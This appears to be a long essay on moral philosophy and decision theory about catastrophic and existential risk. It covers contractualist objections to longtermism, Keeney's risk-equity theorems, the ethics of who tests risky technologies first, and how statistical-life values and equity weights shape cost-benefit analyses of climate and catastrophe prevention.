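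Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, gives a smaller example. Someone can either lower by one in 1,000 the chance that a ship with 1,000 people aboard sinks, or give 1,000 patients a drug that lowers each one's independent risk of death by the same amount. Both options save one life in expectation, but the chance of saving anybody is one in 1,000 for the ship and about 63 per cent for the drug. Moreno thinks extinction is like the ship, because it would affect all future generations together.

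Curran accepts that two projects with the same expected number of lives saved can get different verdicts, though this may seem odd. On her view, an expected number matters only as a guide to what will probably happen, and in Arthur's case it is a poor guide.

One way to defend the research is to have Arthur decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. He would then be comparing deaths with deaths, so he could add up all 100 million and discount the total, which would leave the equivalent of fifty deaths. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from a falling plane. If relevance were decided before discounting, the islander's possible death would make every passenger's convenience irrelevant, and the airline could never use the route. This is a good reply, because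 a ban on every small risk of death would rule out most of ordinary life.

### Equal standing for people not yet born

Everyone in Arthur's example is already alive. Curran's reasoning favours the ten patients over the 100 million citizens only because Arthur can do so little for each citizen. It would still favour the patients if they were going to be born in 2300 and he could save them just as reliably.

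She grants future people the same kind of claims that living people have and sets the non-identity problem aside, so solving that problem would not rebut her argument. She thinks the complaints of people in the far future are usually weak because nobody can influence their lives with much confidence. Her argument doesn't apply where someone can, for example by leaving money in trust.

This rule is impartial in Gert's sense because it does not depend on when a person lives, even though in practice it usually favours people alive now. A planner who applied a pure time discount would reach many of the same decisions, but would give less weight to a death in 2300 than to an equally certain and equally preventable death today.

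Moreno separates the strength of people's needs from the chance of meeting them. Most people who will ever live are probably still to come, so those with the greatest needs, including the person with the worst life, will probably live in the future. If only need mattered, even someone who refused to add up different people's claims would focus on the far future. But Moreno also counts the chance of success, and so favours the near to medium term. The next few centuries may contain many more people than are alive now, and it may be possible to help some of them.

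Moreno rejects aggregation more strictly than Scanlon. Like Taurek, who would toss a coin, Moreno would give one person and a group of five the same chance of rescue. But before any of the six knew whether they would be alone or in the group, they might all have agreed to a policy of saving the larger number. Each would then have had a five in six chance of surviving instead of one in two. Someone who rejects aggregation can accept this policy because it is better for each person considered separately.

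Present and future generations can't make the same agreement, since people alive today know that they would be in the smaller group. Moreno says that defenders of aggregation would be assuming their conclusion if they replied that an impartial person should ignore this knowledge and choose as if they might be born at any time, because their opponents understand impartiality as giving equal chances to the actual people in a conflict. The two sides therefore disagree about what impartiality requires, and neither has to give future people less weight because of when they live.

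Equal standing is harder to see in *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The post compares existential-risk projects with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that distributes bednets. It defends an ex ante version of contractualism, which discounts the claim of each possible future person by the chance that this particular person will ever exist. That chance is tiny, because a man produces around two trillion sperm in his lifetime.

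Suppose a project were certain to save everyone born in the year 2300. Each possible person would still have almost no claim to it, because each is very unlikely to be born. Future people would lose out merely because nobody can yet say who they will be. Curran avoids this by assuming a fixed population. This makes her version easier to defend as impartial, but it also leaves out extinction's effect on how many people ever live.

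### When a complaint about catastrophe is strong

People alive today might also die in a global catastrophe, and their complaints don't depend on how many people will live in the future. Rethink Priorities concedes that contractualists should prefer a project to bednets if the risk to living people is high enough and the project can lower it by enough.

The necessary risk reduction may be smaller than Arthur's example suggests. At $4,000 per life saved and a few dollars per net, each bednet lowers somebody's risk of death by roughly one in 1,000. According to Rethink Priorities, people often assume that a project might lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. If that extinction would happen within the lifetimes of people now alive, each of them has a complaint about a tenth as strong as that of a person who needs a net, whereas the ratio in Arthur's example was one to two million. A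 partial aggregator could easily treat a complaint a tenth as strong as relevant, and eight billion people would have one.

These figures do not help with every hazard. Toby Ord puts the risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike at about one in a million, so even a perfect defence could not lower it by more than that. Curran stresses that the size of the reduction matters, not the original risk. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction and a project lowered it by one in two million, each person's complaint would be as weak as that of each of Arthur's 100 million citizens. She allows a possible exception for prioritarians, since people in such danger already have bad prospects.

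The strength of a complaint also depends on how bad the harm would be. Rethink Priorities compares halving one person's risk of fifty years of torture, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, with halving another person's risk of death, from 20 to 10 per cent. The first person arguably has the stronger claim, despite the much smaller change in risk. This matters for existential risks other than extinction, such as a permanent and brutal dictatorship. But Rethink Priorities doubts that such claims often outweigh others, because the probability of any particular horror may be extremely low.

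Some long-term projects are reliable but do little for each person. Curran imagines speeding up human progress by five years through research, health care and education. Generations of people would be slightly better off, and the total gain might be vast. Yet each person's complaint would be weak because the benefit to them, though likely, would be small.

### What it costs to refuse aggregation

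Anyone who judges complaints ex post has to give up ex ante Pareto, the attractive principle that we should choose one option over another if it gives everyone better prospects. Curran describes a disease that will kill exactly one person in a million, though nobody knows who. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone who took it nauseous. Each person would rather run the risk than be sick, so ex ante nobody wants the pill. Ex post, one person will die without it, and that complaint is stronger than any complaint about nausea. Judging ex post therefore favors handing out the pill, even though everyone has better prospects without it.

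Vaccines can create the opposite problem, which Johann Frick discusses in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), as Rethink Priorities reports. A mass vaccination programme may improve each person's prospects and still be practically certain to harm a few people seriously. It is justifiable to everyone when judged ex ante, but the people it harms seem to have a strong complaint when it is judged ex post. Frick's example is a good reason to prefer the ex ante version of contractualism.

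The ex ante version has a serious problem of its own. A reader of the *If Contractualism, Then AMF* post imagined two missiles, only one of which can be shot down. One will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other will kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities. Each city dweller has only a tiny chance of being killed, so on the ex ante view Bob has by far the strongest claim, and we must save him and let the 1,000 die.

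The same difficulty arises with bednets. A large distribution is almost certain to save many lives, but it doesn't raise any single recipient's chance of survival by much. Another reader pointed out that contractualists would apparently have to spend a billion dollars curing one identified patient before buying any nets. Fischer answered that donors could treat all risks of death as relevant to one another. But then the small risks of death that extinction poses to living people would count as relevant too. Fischer called the problem bad but not fatal, and said he keeps ex ante contractualism as one theory among several because every moral theory has some horrible implications.

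Refusing aggregation also makes it hard to justify ordinary disaster planning. Curran supposes that a volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could save Donald, who is dying of a curable illness in another city. Since the residents would live or die together, Donald has the strongest complaint both ex ante and ex post. Curran admits that this is hard to accept, because it seems obvious that a government may protect the city.

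One answer is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protects enough cities can expect to save one, and it can justify the programme ex post by pointing to that city's residents. But with risks as low as 0.05 per cent, it would need about 2,400 independent projects for a 70 per cent chance of saving a city, and about 6,000 for a 95 per cent chance. At 70 per cent, the residents' complaints are still weaker than Donald's, so only a partial aggregator could approve the programme. Curran adds that a government could attach a useless project to a successful programme and claim the same justification for it. Projects like Arthur's each have one chance in two million of success, so a government would need about six million of them for a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

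In her other answer, she considers why the chance of saving lives is low. Evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings are known to work. They may save nobody this year, but the longer they last, the more likely they are to be needed in a disaster. She thinks this isn't true of typical efforts to influence the far future, because looking further ahead doesn't make anyone more confident of their effects.

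This second answer depends on counting the city's later residents equally, and it may cover more than Curran intends. She lists asteroid impacts among the catastrophes her argument applies to. But a system that could reliably deflect asteroids would very probably be needed one day if people kept it working for long enough. By her own reasoning, contractualists could then support it ex post for the sake of people not yet born.

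Curran doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. She finds it hard to believe that the bystander may let the train kill the man, or that it is wrong for governments to guard against catastrophes, and she suspects that no consistent moral theory can accommodate both judgements. Scanlon meant contractualism to cover only what people owe to each other, not the whole of morality, so a government might owe Donald his treatment and still have other reasons to protect the city. Rethink Priorities suggests that what we owe to each other could take priority over such reasons, but a planner who thinks millions of lives are at stake is unlikely to agree.

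## Mathematical results on sharing risk, and who should face it first

Curran and Moreno can judge two projects differently even when both save the same expected number of lives, because in one project people would live or die together. Decision analysts, who use mathematics to study how organisations should choose, have worked on this difference since 1980. They usually hold the total risk fixed and ask how a planner should spread it over the population.

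### Keeney's theorem

Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) defines two aims that most planners would want to have. Risk equity is a preference for spreading a given total risk evenly across people. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding many deaths at once, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Keeney proved that the two conflict if a planner judges policies only by the number of deaths and people's risks are independent, meaning that one person's death doesn't change the probability of another's.

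Two people are enough to show why. Suppose Ann dies with probability p and Ben with probability q, and let u(n) be the utility the planner gives to n deaths. Both die with probability pq, exactly one dies with probability p + q − 2pq, and neither dies with probability 1 − p − q + pq. Multiplying each probability by its utility and collecting terms gives an expected utility of

u(0) + (p + q)[u(1) − u(0)] + pq[u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)].

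If the planner keeps the total p + q fixed, only the last term can change, and pq is largest when p and q are equal. Equalising the risks therefore raises expected utility if the last bracket is positive and lowers it if the bracket is negative. The bracket equals the loss of utility from the first death minus the loss from the second, so it is positive only if the second death matters less than the first.

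Suppose Ann has a 20 per cent risk of death and Ben has none. There is an 80 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 20 per cent chance that one person does. If each has a 10 per cent risk instead, the chances are 81 per cent that nobody dies, 18 per cent that one person dies and 1 per cent that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. Let u(n) be the value a planner assigns to n deaths. If u(0) = 0, u(1) = −1 and u(2) = −3, equalising the risks lowers the expected value from −0.2 to −0.21, a loss equal to a hundredth of one death. If u(2) = −1.5 instead, equalising raises the expected value to −0.195, and if u(2) = −2 it makes no difference.

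The theorem holds for larger populations too. Suppose one person in a town of 100 is certain to die and the others are safe. If everyone has an independent 1 per cent risk instead, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, but also a 26 per cent chance that at least two people do. (In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), a majority of respondents showed catastrophe aversion in a choice of this sort.)

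Most people who want to spread risk evenly think it unfair for Ann to carry all of it, but u(n) can't reflect that unfairness because it depends only on how many people die. A planner who uses u(n) can favour equal risks only by holding that a second death matters less than a first, which hardly anyone who cares about fairness believes. Keeney's proof is a good reason to stop judging policies by death tolls alone, but it doesn't show that fairness and caution are incompatible.

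Whether a planner should be averse to catastrophes is also debatable. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a one in four chance of being on it however they divide up, yet Schelling thought they should fly together, because if they died, hardly anyone would be left to grieve. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, by contrast, compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one in a million chance of losing 200 million. He would give priority to the second, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Both are right about their own cases. Schelling's reason even applies to extinction, which leaves no mourners, but the absence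 of grief is a very small consolation for everything else extinction would destroy.

### When people's risks are linked

Independence is a poor assumption for hurricanes, epidemics or wars. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, drop it. The probability that both people die is then

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where ρ is the correlation between their risks, which is positive if they tend to die together and negative if they tend not to. This probability replaces pq in the last term of the planner's expected utility. Equalising two risks makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic exactly when it makes a double death more likely. That always happens if the correlation stays the same or rises, but a big enough fall in the correlation can cancel the effect or reverse it.

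Bernard and her co-authors start with independent risks of 50 and 25 per cent, then equalise them at 37.5 per cent in three ways. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 throughout.

| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25%, independent | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 37.5% each, never together | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 37.5% each, slight negative correlation | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
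| 37.5% each, always together | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

In the third row, a correlation of only about −0.07 is enough to make equality free.

A lottery can do the same for Ann and Ben. If they toss a coin to decide who takes the whole 20 per cent risk, each faces a 10 per cent risk before the toss, and they can never both die. The distribution of deaths is the same as when only Ann was in danger.

Splitting a budget sometimes has this effect too. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, imagine two cities of fifty people each and a hurricane that might destroy either. Suppose each city has a 20 per cent chance of destruction. The government can protect one city completely, or divide its money and halve the risk to both. Either way there is a 20 per cent chance that fifty people die, but dividing the money gives everyone a 10 per cent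 risk instead of leaving half of them with a 20 per cent risk and the rest with none.

Larger groups are harder to analyse because the correlation between each pair of people no longer determines the chance that everyone dies. In one of Bernard's examples, three people face risks of 75, 25 and 50 per cent, with no correlation between any two of them, and the chance that all three die is one in eight. After the planner equalises the risks at 50 per cent, the pairs remain uncorrelated, but either nobody dies or exactly two people do. The number of deaths varies more than before, but the chance that all three die falls to zero. A planner who worries mainly about extinction should therefore calculate its probability directly, because the variance can rise while the chance of extinction falls.

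New technology often makes people's risks more equal but also links them. Bernard and her co-authors mention car navigation systems, which might protect bad drivers nearly as well as good ones, but a single software bug could crash every car on the same day. A vaccine or food supplement that everyone depends on could have the same drawback. Each person's risk might be small and equal, but there would be a new way for the whole population to die at once.

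### Extinction as a perfectly shared risk

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, compares three ways of spreading one expected death over three people: all three share a one in three chance of dying together, exactly one dies and each is equally likely to be the victim, or one particular person is certain to die. Someone who wants equal outcomes ranks the shared risk first, because everyone always has the same fate, while someone who wants to avoid catastrophe ranks it last. Someone who wants equal chances ranks the first two arrangements equally and above the third.

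Extinction risk is shared risk on the largest scale. If 8 billion people each have a one in 1,000 risk of death, 8 million deaths are expected. If the risks are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be within 10,000 of that. If everyone instead faces a single one in 1,000 risk of extinction, the number will be either zero or 8 billion. Everyone has the same chance beforehand and the same fate afterwards, so nobody could complain of inequality, even if the worst possible outcome occurs and everyone dies.

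Equality of risk therefore can't be a planner's only aim. Suppose a crew could deflect the asteroid that threatens everyone, at a one in 1,000 risk to themselves. The mission would remove the danger to everyone else and leave the crew no worse off, but risk would no longer be equally shared, so a planner who cared only about equality would have to cancel it.

Keeney's formula also explains why refuges divide people into those protected and those left at risk. Let Ann and Ben be two isolated communities that together make up humanity. Count the loss of either community as −1 and the loss of all later generations, which happens only if both die, as a further −1,000. Then u(2) is −1,002 and the bracket is −1,000. Moving from risks of 20 and 0 per cent to independent risks of 10 per cent each creates a 1 per cent chance of losing both, which adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the expected loss. That is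 five times the loss if both communities died and nobody would have come after them. The planner's special aversion to losing both comes entirely from counting future people, not from a dislike of large disasters as such. The calculation doesn't determine which community should be safe, so the planner could decide by lot, giving each the same risk before the draw without making extinction more likely.

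### Fair chances and fair outcomes

In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Ralph Keeney and Robert Winkler distinguish two kinds of risk equity. Ex ante equity concerns the process that exposes people to danger, and ex post equity concerns how the deaths are distributed. Their model includes both alongside the number of deaths, so a planner can value equal chances without treating a second death as less important than the first.

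In the earlier case where Ann and Ben are individuals, equalising their risks adds 0.01 expected deaths. If the planner also thinks each percentage point of difference between their risks is as bad as 0.001 deaths, closing the 20-point gap is worth 0.02 deaths, which outweighs the added 0.01, so equalising is right. Keeney's conflict remains, but as a trade-off in which the planner has to say how much fairness is worth. According to *Evaluating life or death prospects* (Bovens and Fleurbaey, 2012), it is easier to respect ex ante and ex post aims together when everyone either lives or dies than when well-being can take any value.

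Under many familiar theories, it makes no difference whether people share a risk fairly. Peter Diamond complained in 1967 that utilitarians see no difference between tossing a coin to decide which of two people dies and choosing the victim outright, since one person dies either way. Rheinberger and Treich show that prioritarians who judge ex post are equally indifferent, while those who judge ex ante prefer the coin. Suppose life counts as 1, death as 0, and the planner adds the square roots of each person's expected well-being. Tossing the coin then scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, while choosing a victim scores 1. But an even chance that both people die also scores 1.41, so the planner would rate a risk of killing both the same as a coin toss that kills exactly one.

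Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends a compromise that behaves like an ex post rule when the final distribution of well-being is known in advance and like an ex ante rule when risk creates no inequality. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these levels over the outcomes. With the square root again, an outcome in which half the population dies is worth (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = 0.25 per person, while a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies is worth 0.5. The planner should therefore accept up to a 75 per cent chance of extinction rather than let half of humanity die for certain. Because dislike of unequal outcomes can favour risking everyone's death in this way, a planner who uses such a rule for existential risks needs to add the value of future generations separately.

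The case for lotteries depends on whether fair chances matter in themselves. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* argues that they do. In his example, Annabelle and Beatrice both need a kidney, the hospital has only one, and neither has the better claim. Stefánsson thinks it is better to toss a coin than to give the kidney to Annabelle outright. He also defends a more general principle: if two people are alike in every other morally relevant way, it is better to raise the survival chance of the one more likely to die than to give the same increase to the other.

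His opponents can appeal to State Dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the world turns out. One patient lives and one dies whichever way the coin lands, so by this principle tossing it can't be better than choosing Annabelle. Stefánsson replies that there is independent reason to reject the principle, because it stops a planner from properly respecting people's own preferences. Some philosophers still deny that the toss has any value, but even they have a practical reason to use one, since it prevents the hospital director from favouring friends.

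### A trial on ten people

So far the total risk has been fixed, but a planner who can expose people in stages may be able to reduce it. Suppose a new technology would protect 1,000 people from some danger, but has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that kills everyone who uses it. If all 1,000 start using it at once, the expected number of deaths is 100. If ten people try it first, and any flaw is sure to show before the rest begin, the expected number falls to one. But those ten people bear all the risk, at 10 per cent each.

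The trial makes 990 people safer and leaves the other ten with the same risk they would have had anyway. That makes it hard to take seriously a concern only for equal risk, which would mean exposing everybody at once. If the planner chooses the ten by lot, everyone has a 1 per cent chance of selection and a 0.1 per cent risk of death before the draw. The lottery doesn't change the distribution of deaths, which is a 90 per cent chance of none and a 10 per cent chance of ten.

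The ten may still object that nobody had to use the technology. Suppose an epidemic will arrive after the trial and kill 5 per cent of unprotected people, while the technology, if sound, protects completely. Doing nothing would mean 50 expected deaths. With the trial, the expected number is about six: one from the trial itself and five from the chance that a flaw leaves everyone else unprotected. The trial cuts the risk to each of the other 990 people from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but doubles each tester's risk to 10 per cent.

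If the epidemic would kill 20 per cent of unprotected people, the testers also gain from the trial, since their risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent. But the others' risk falls to 2 per cent, so everyone would still prefer that someone else went first. The size of the original danger determines whether going first is a sacrifice or just a smaller benefit, and anyone recruiting testers ought to tell them which it is.

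### What could justify going first

The ten might volunteer. Bovens thinks a government can reasonably spend money on making city cycling safer before it does the same for base-jumping, even if both kill the same number of people, because base-jumpers choose an unusually dangerous hobby. Volunteers in a trial also choose their risk, but they take it to benefit other people. Their choice may justify exposing them, but it doesn't lower their claim to help if something goes wrong, and arguably raises it.

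Consent means less when people are desperate. Since a small payment helps poor people more, a planner who raises the offer until ten people accept will tend to recruit them, and they may agree more because they need the money than because they find the risk acceptable. It would be better to pay enough to attract people who could easily refuse, and then draw lots among all the volunteers. Barring poor people from volunteering would take away an option that some of them want. The planner should also promise the finished technology to anyone who declines, because threatening to withhold it would also pressure people to volunteer.

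A compulsory lottery avoids recruiting the poor, provided the rich can't buy their way out. The argument for it is that it improves everyone's prospects. With the 5 per cent epidemic, each person's risk before the draw falls to about 0.6 per cent. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against relying on prior prospects when some people will end up much worse off than others. The planner knows before the draw that ten people will soon face a 10 per cent risk for everyone else's sake, and not knowing their names seems a poor reason to ignore them. But the trial can't go ahead unless somebody takes the risk, and a draw is easier to defend to the losers than choosing them would be.

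Stefánsson's principle supports the draw. It also implies that once the planner has drawn the names, the ten people chosen should have first claim on doctors and antidotes, because they are now the most likely to die. Taken strictly, the principle might even favour drawing again, since the chances are no longer equal. A planner who redrew every time would never start the trial, so everyone has to agree in advance to let the first result stand.

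The planner must also decide whether to draw individuals or households. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (Fishburn and Straffin, 1989) discusses dispersive equity, which Gajdos and colleagues explain as a concern for spreading risk across groups such as families and neighbourhoods. Drawing ten individuals prevents one village from losing ten people, but Schelling's family might prefer to be chosen or spared together.

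Compensation can cover injuries and lost earnings, but a tester who dies can't receive it. The planner can pay before the trial or promise money to the family, but that promise is worthless if the accident also bankrupts or kills whoever made it. If the accident causes extinction, nobody can compensate anyone.

For people who bear a risk, a share of the benefit is often more useful than cash. Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) begins with projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risks and a different group gets the benefits. Testing a vaccine in a country that could never afford it would have the same fault. Giving testers immediate protection and guaranteeing their community a supply would correct this. In the 5 per cent epidemic, however, even protected testers would have been safer without the trial.

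Rotating testers spreads the risk more evenly when there are many trials. Suppose ten technologies need testing, one after another, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If the same ten people test them all, each tester has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving the series. If ten new people test each technology, 100 people each face a single 10 per cent risk. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases if the planner replaces any testers who die. But rotation does little for a technology that people will introduce only once, because there is no later trial for others to take part in.

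All these arrangements assume that the trial works. If only 60 per cent of fatal flaws show in time, the trial leaves about 41 expected deaths instead of one, and the people waiting for the result are also in danger. A longer trial would catch more flaws, but the epidemic may arrive first. If the flaw kills only one user in five, independently, there is an 11 per cent chance that all ten testers survive it and give false reassurance. Exposing a larger group first can therefore be kinder. Using thirty testers cuts total expected deaths from about 2.3 to 0.6, even though expected deaths among the testers rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

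The harm may also spread beyond the testers, as when fallout from American nuclear tests reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands. If a flawed technology also has a one in ten chance of killing everyone outside the trial, the ten-person trial carries 10.9 expected deaths and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 people die. The other 990 people are then unwitting participants, and the ten volunteers had no authority to consent for them. Before a trial of anything that can reproduce, spread through the air or alter the climate, the planner needs the agreement of everybody it could reach, or at least of institutions that can fairly speak for them.

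People who are not yet born can't give such agreement. Suppose a buried store of dangerous material is safe for 150 years and then leaks. The present generation benefits, but the first people exposed to the leak could not volunteer, enter a draw or take an earlier turn. A trust fund could pay them if it survives that long, and they would have some control if their engineers could open and repair the store. If the material can be neither retrieved nor contained, the planner has no arrangement to offer them and must justify the risk without claiming they agreed to it.

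## Economic models and the people they count

The calculations so far have counted every expected death equally. Government economists usually work in money instead, which lets them compare saving lives with building roads or cutting taxes. But once they put a price on risk, a poor person's death can count for less than a rich person's.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists begin with what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to measure this. Researchers can survey a representative sample of people, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

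If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. This total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The figure is based on small changes in risk, and few people would accept certain death for that amount.

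Richer people pay more for safety because they have more to spend. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, the figure for someone who earns $5,000 a year is a tenth of the figure for someone who earns $50,000. Poor people pay less because they have more urgent uses for the money, such as food, not because they care less about staying alive. American agencies generally apply one average figure to all Americans, so the difference shows up mainly when economists add up deaths in several countries.

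The lower figure makes sense when the people in danger are also the people who pay for protection. Suppose a village has to pay for its own flood wall. If the government valued each villager's life at $11.8 million, it might make the villagers buy a wall so expensive that they could no longer afford medicine. This reasoning doesn't justify the lower figure when somebody else creates the danger or would pay to remove it.

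### The dispute in the 1995 climate assessment

Climate change is a danger of that sort, and in 1995 it led to a public dispute over the monetary value of a life. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, was finishing its second assessment. A team of economists led by David Pearce wrote the chapter on damages, drawing on studies that valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest.

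Suppose climate change kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones. If a model values each death at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones, the damage comes to $15 billion and $13.5 billion, so poor countries have nine-tenths of the deaths but less than half of the damage. If the model valued every death at $1.5 million, the total would be $150 billion instead of $28.5 billion, and the case for cutting emissions would be much stronger.

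Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, organised opposition to the figures, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected them. Pearce answered that the figures measured what people would pay to reduce risk, not what people were worth. The chapter kept its figures, but the summary that governments approved stated there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

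Pearce was right about what the figures measured, but his critics had the better argument about how to use them, because the people most likely to die had done little to cause the danger and nobody was asking them to pay for the remedy.

### Negishi weights and equity weights

Economists who build combined models of the economy and the climate face the same problem even when nobody puts a price on a death. They usually assume that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If they then maximise total well-being, the best policy is an enormous transfer of money from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happens to the climate.

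To avoid that result, many modellers have used weights based on a theorem the economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960. The weights are largest for the regions where an extra dollar does the least good. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and everyone earns $50,000 in Richland and $5,000 in Poorland. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds 1/50,000 to a Richlander's well-being and 1/5,000 to a Poorlander's. Negishi weights of 10 for Richland and 1 for Poorland make both contributions equal to 1/5,000. Transfers no longer look worthwhile, but only because each Richlander's well-being now counts ten times as much as each Poorlander's.

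In a 2011 article in *Climatic Change*, the economist Elizabeth Stanton objected that these weights build today's inequality into the results, and that policymakers who rely on the models may not know it. She also found that the modellers inconsistently apply diminishing returns between generations but not between countries. They count a dollar for less when it goes to richer descendants, but treat it as worth the same to a Richlander and a Poorlander.

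The inconsistency happens to suit rich people alive today. Diminishing returns between generations reduce what they must give up for their descendants, while the weights cancel the diminishing returns between countries, which would increase what they must give up for poorer people.

Equity weights do the reverse of Negishi weights. An economist multiplies each gain or loss by how much good a dollar does for the people affected, so with logarithmic well-being a dollar in Poorland counts ten times as much as a dollar in Richland. Suppose a statistical life is worth $10 million in Richland and $1 million in Poorland, and an international fund can save either 100 Richlanders or 900 Poorlanders. Without weights, the fund would save the Richlanders, because their lives are valued at $1 billion in total and the Poorlanders' at $900 million. With equity weights, every life counts as $10 million,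 so the Poorlanders' lives are valued at $9 billion and the fund would save them instead.

The lives count equally here only because the two adjustments cancel exactly. If people's spending on safety rises faster than their income, a statistical life in Poorland might be worth about $316,000. A weight of ten brings that to $3.2 million, so a Poorlander's death would count for less than a third of a Richlander's. If a dollar's usefulness falls faster with income than the logarithm implies, the weight might be 32 instead of ten, and a $1 million life in Poorland would count as $32 million. A planner who wants every death to count equally would do better to use one figure for everybody.

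Equity weights are still useful for losses other than deaths, and for costs. If Poorland had to pay $500 million towards the fund, that payment should count as $5 billion. A planner who weighted only the benefits could make poor people pay for protection that they can't afford.

### Harm abroad in American cost-benefit analysis

Weighting doesn't help people whose deaths an economist leaves out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included harm to people in other countries in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide emissions. In November 2023 it also revised Circular A-4, the general guidance for regulators, to give agencies more room to count effects abroad and allow them to weight costs and benefits by income.

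In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that revision and bring back the 2003 version. He also disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the carbon estimates. The 2003 guidance tells agencies to focus on costs and benefits to U.S. citizens and residents, and to report effects abroad separately. An agency that followed it could report that a rule would save 900 foreigners, but it would not count those lives in the main total.

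### A case for prevention that counts only living Americans

Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10 per cent existential risk from artificial intelligence, a 3 per cent existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe.

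That is about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive in the coming decade, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

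Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a programme of vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, safer handling of nuclear weapons and research on AI safety. The programme would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation.

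At $7 million each, the lowest of the Transportation Department's figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the benefit falls to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if people born later are not counted.

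These are their cautious assumptions. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, and estimate that the benefits would then be over 5 times the costs. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ratio is over 20.

The reduction in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This claim is a judgement, though a modest one. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one world in 1,600. A reduction of 0.5 points is a much bolder claim, because it would remove over a quarter of all the risk in the decade.

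Some of the risk may also not be a risk of dying, because Ord's figure for AI covers any catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and some of those might leave most people alive. If AI is excluded, the risk of catastrophe falls from 1.85 to about 0.8 per cent per decade, and a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove an eighth of it.

The case for the pandemic part of the programme is stronger, because it doesn't depend on estimates for events that have never happened. One study put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the risk is around 1 per cent a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

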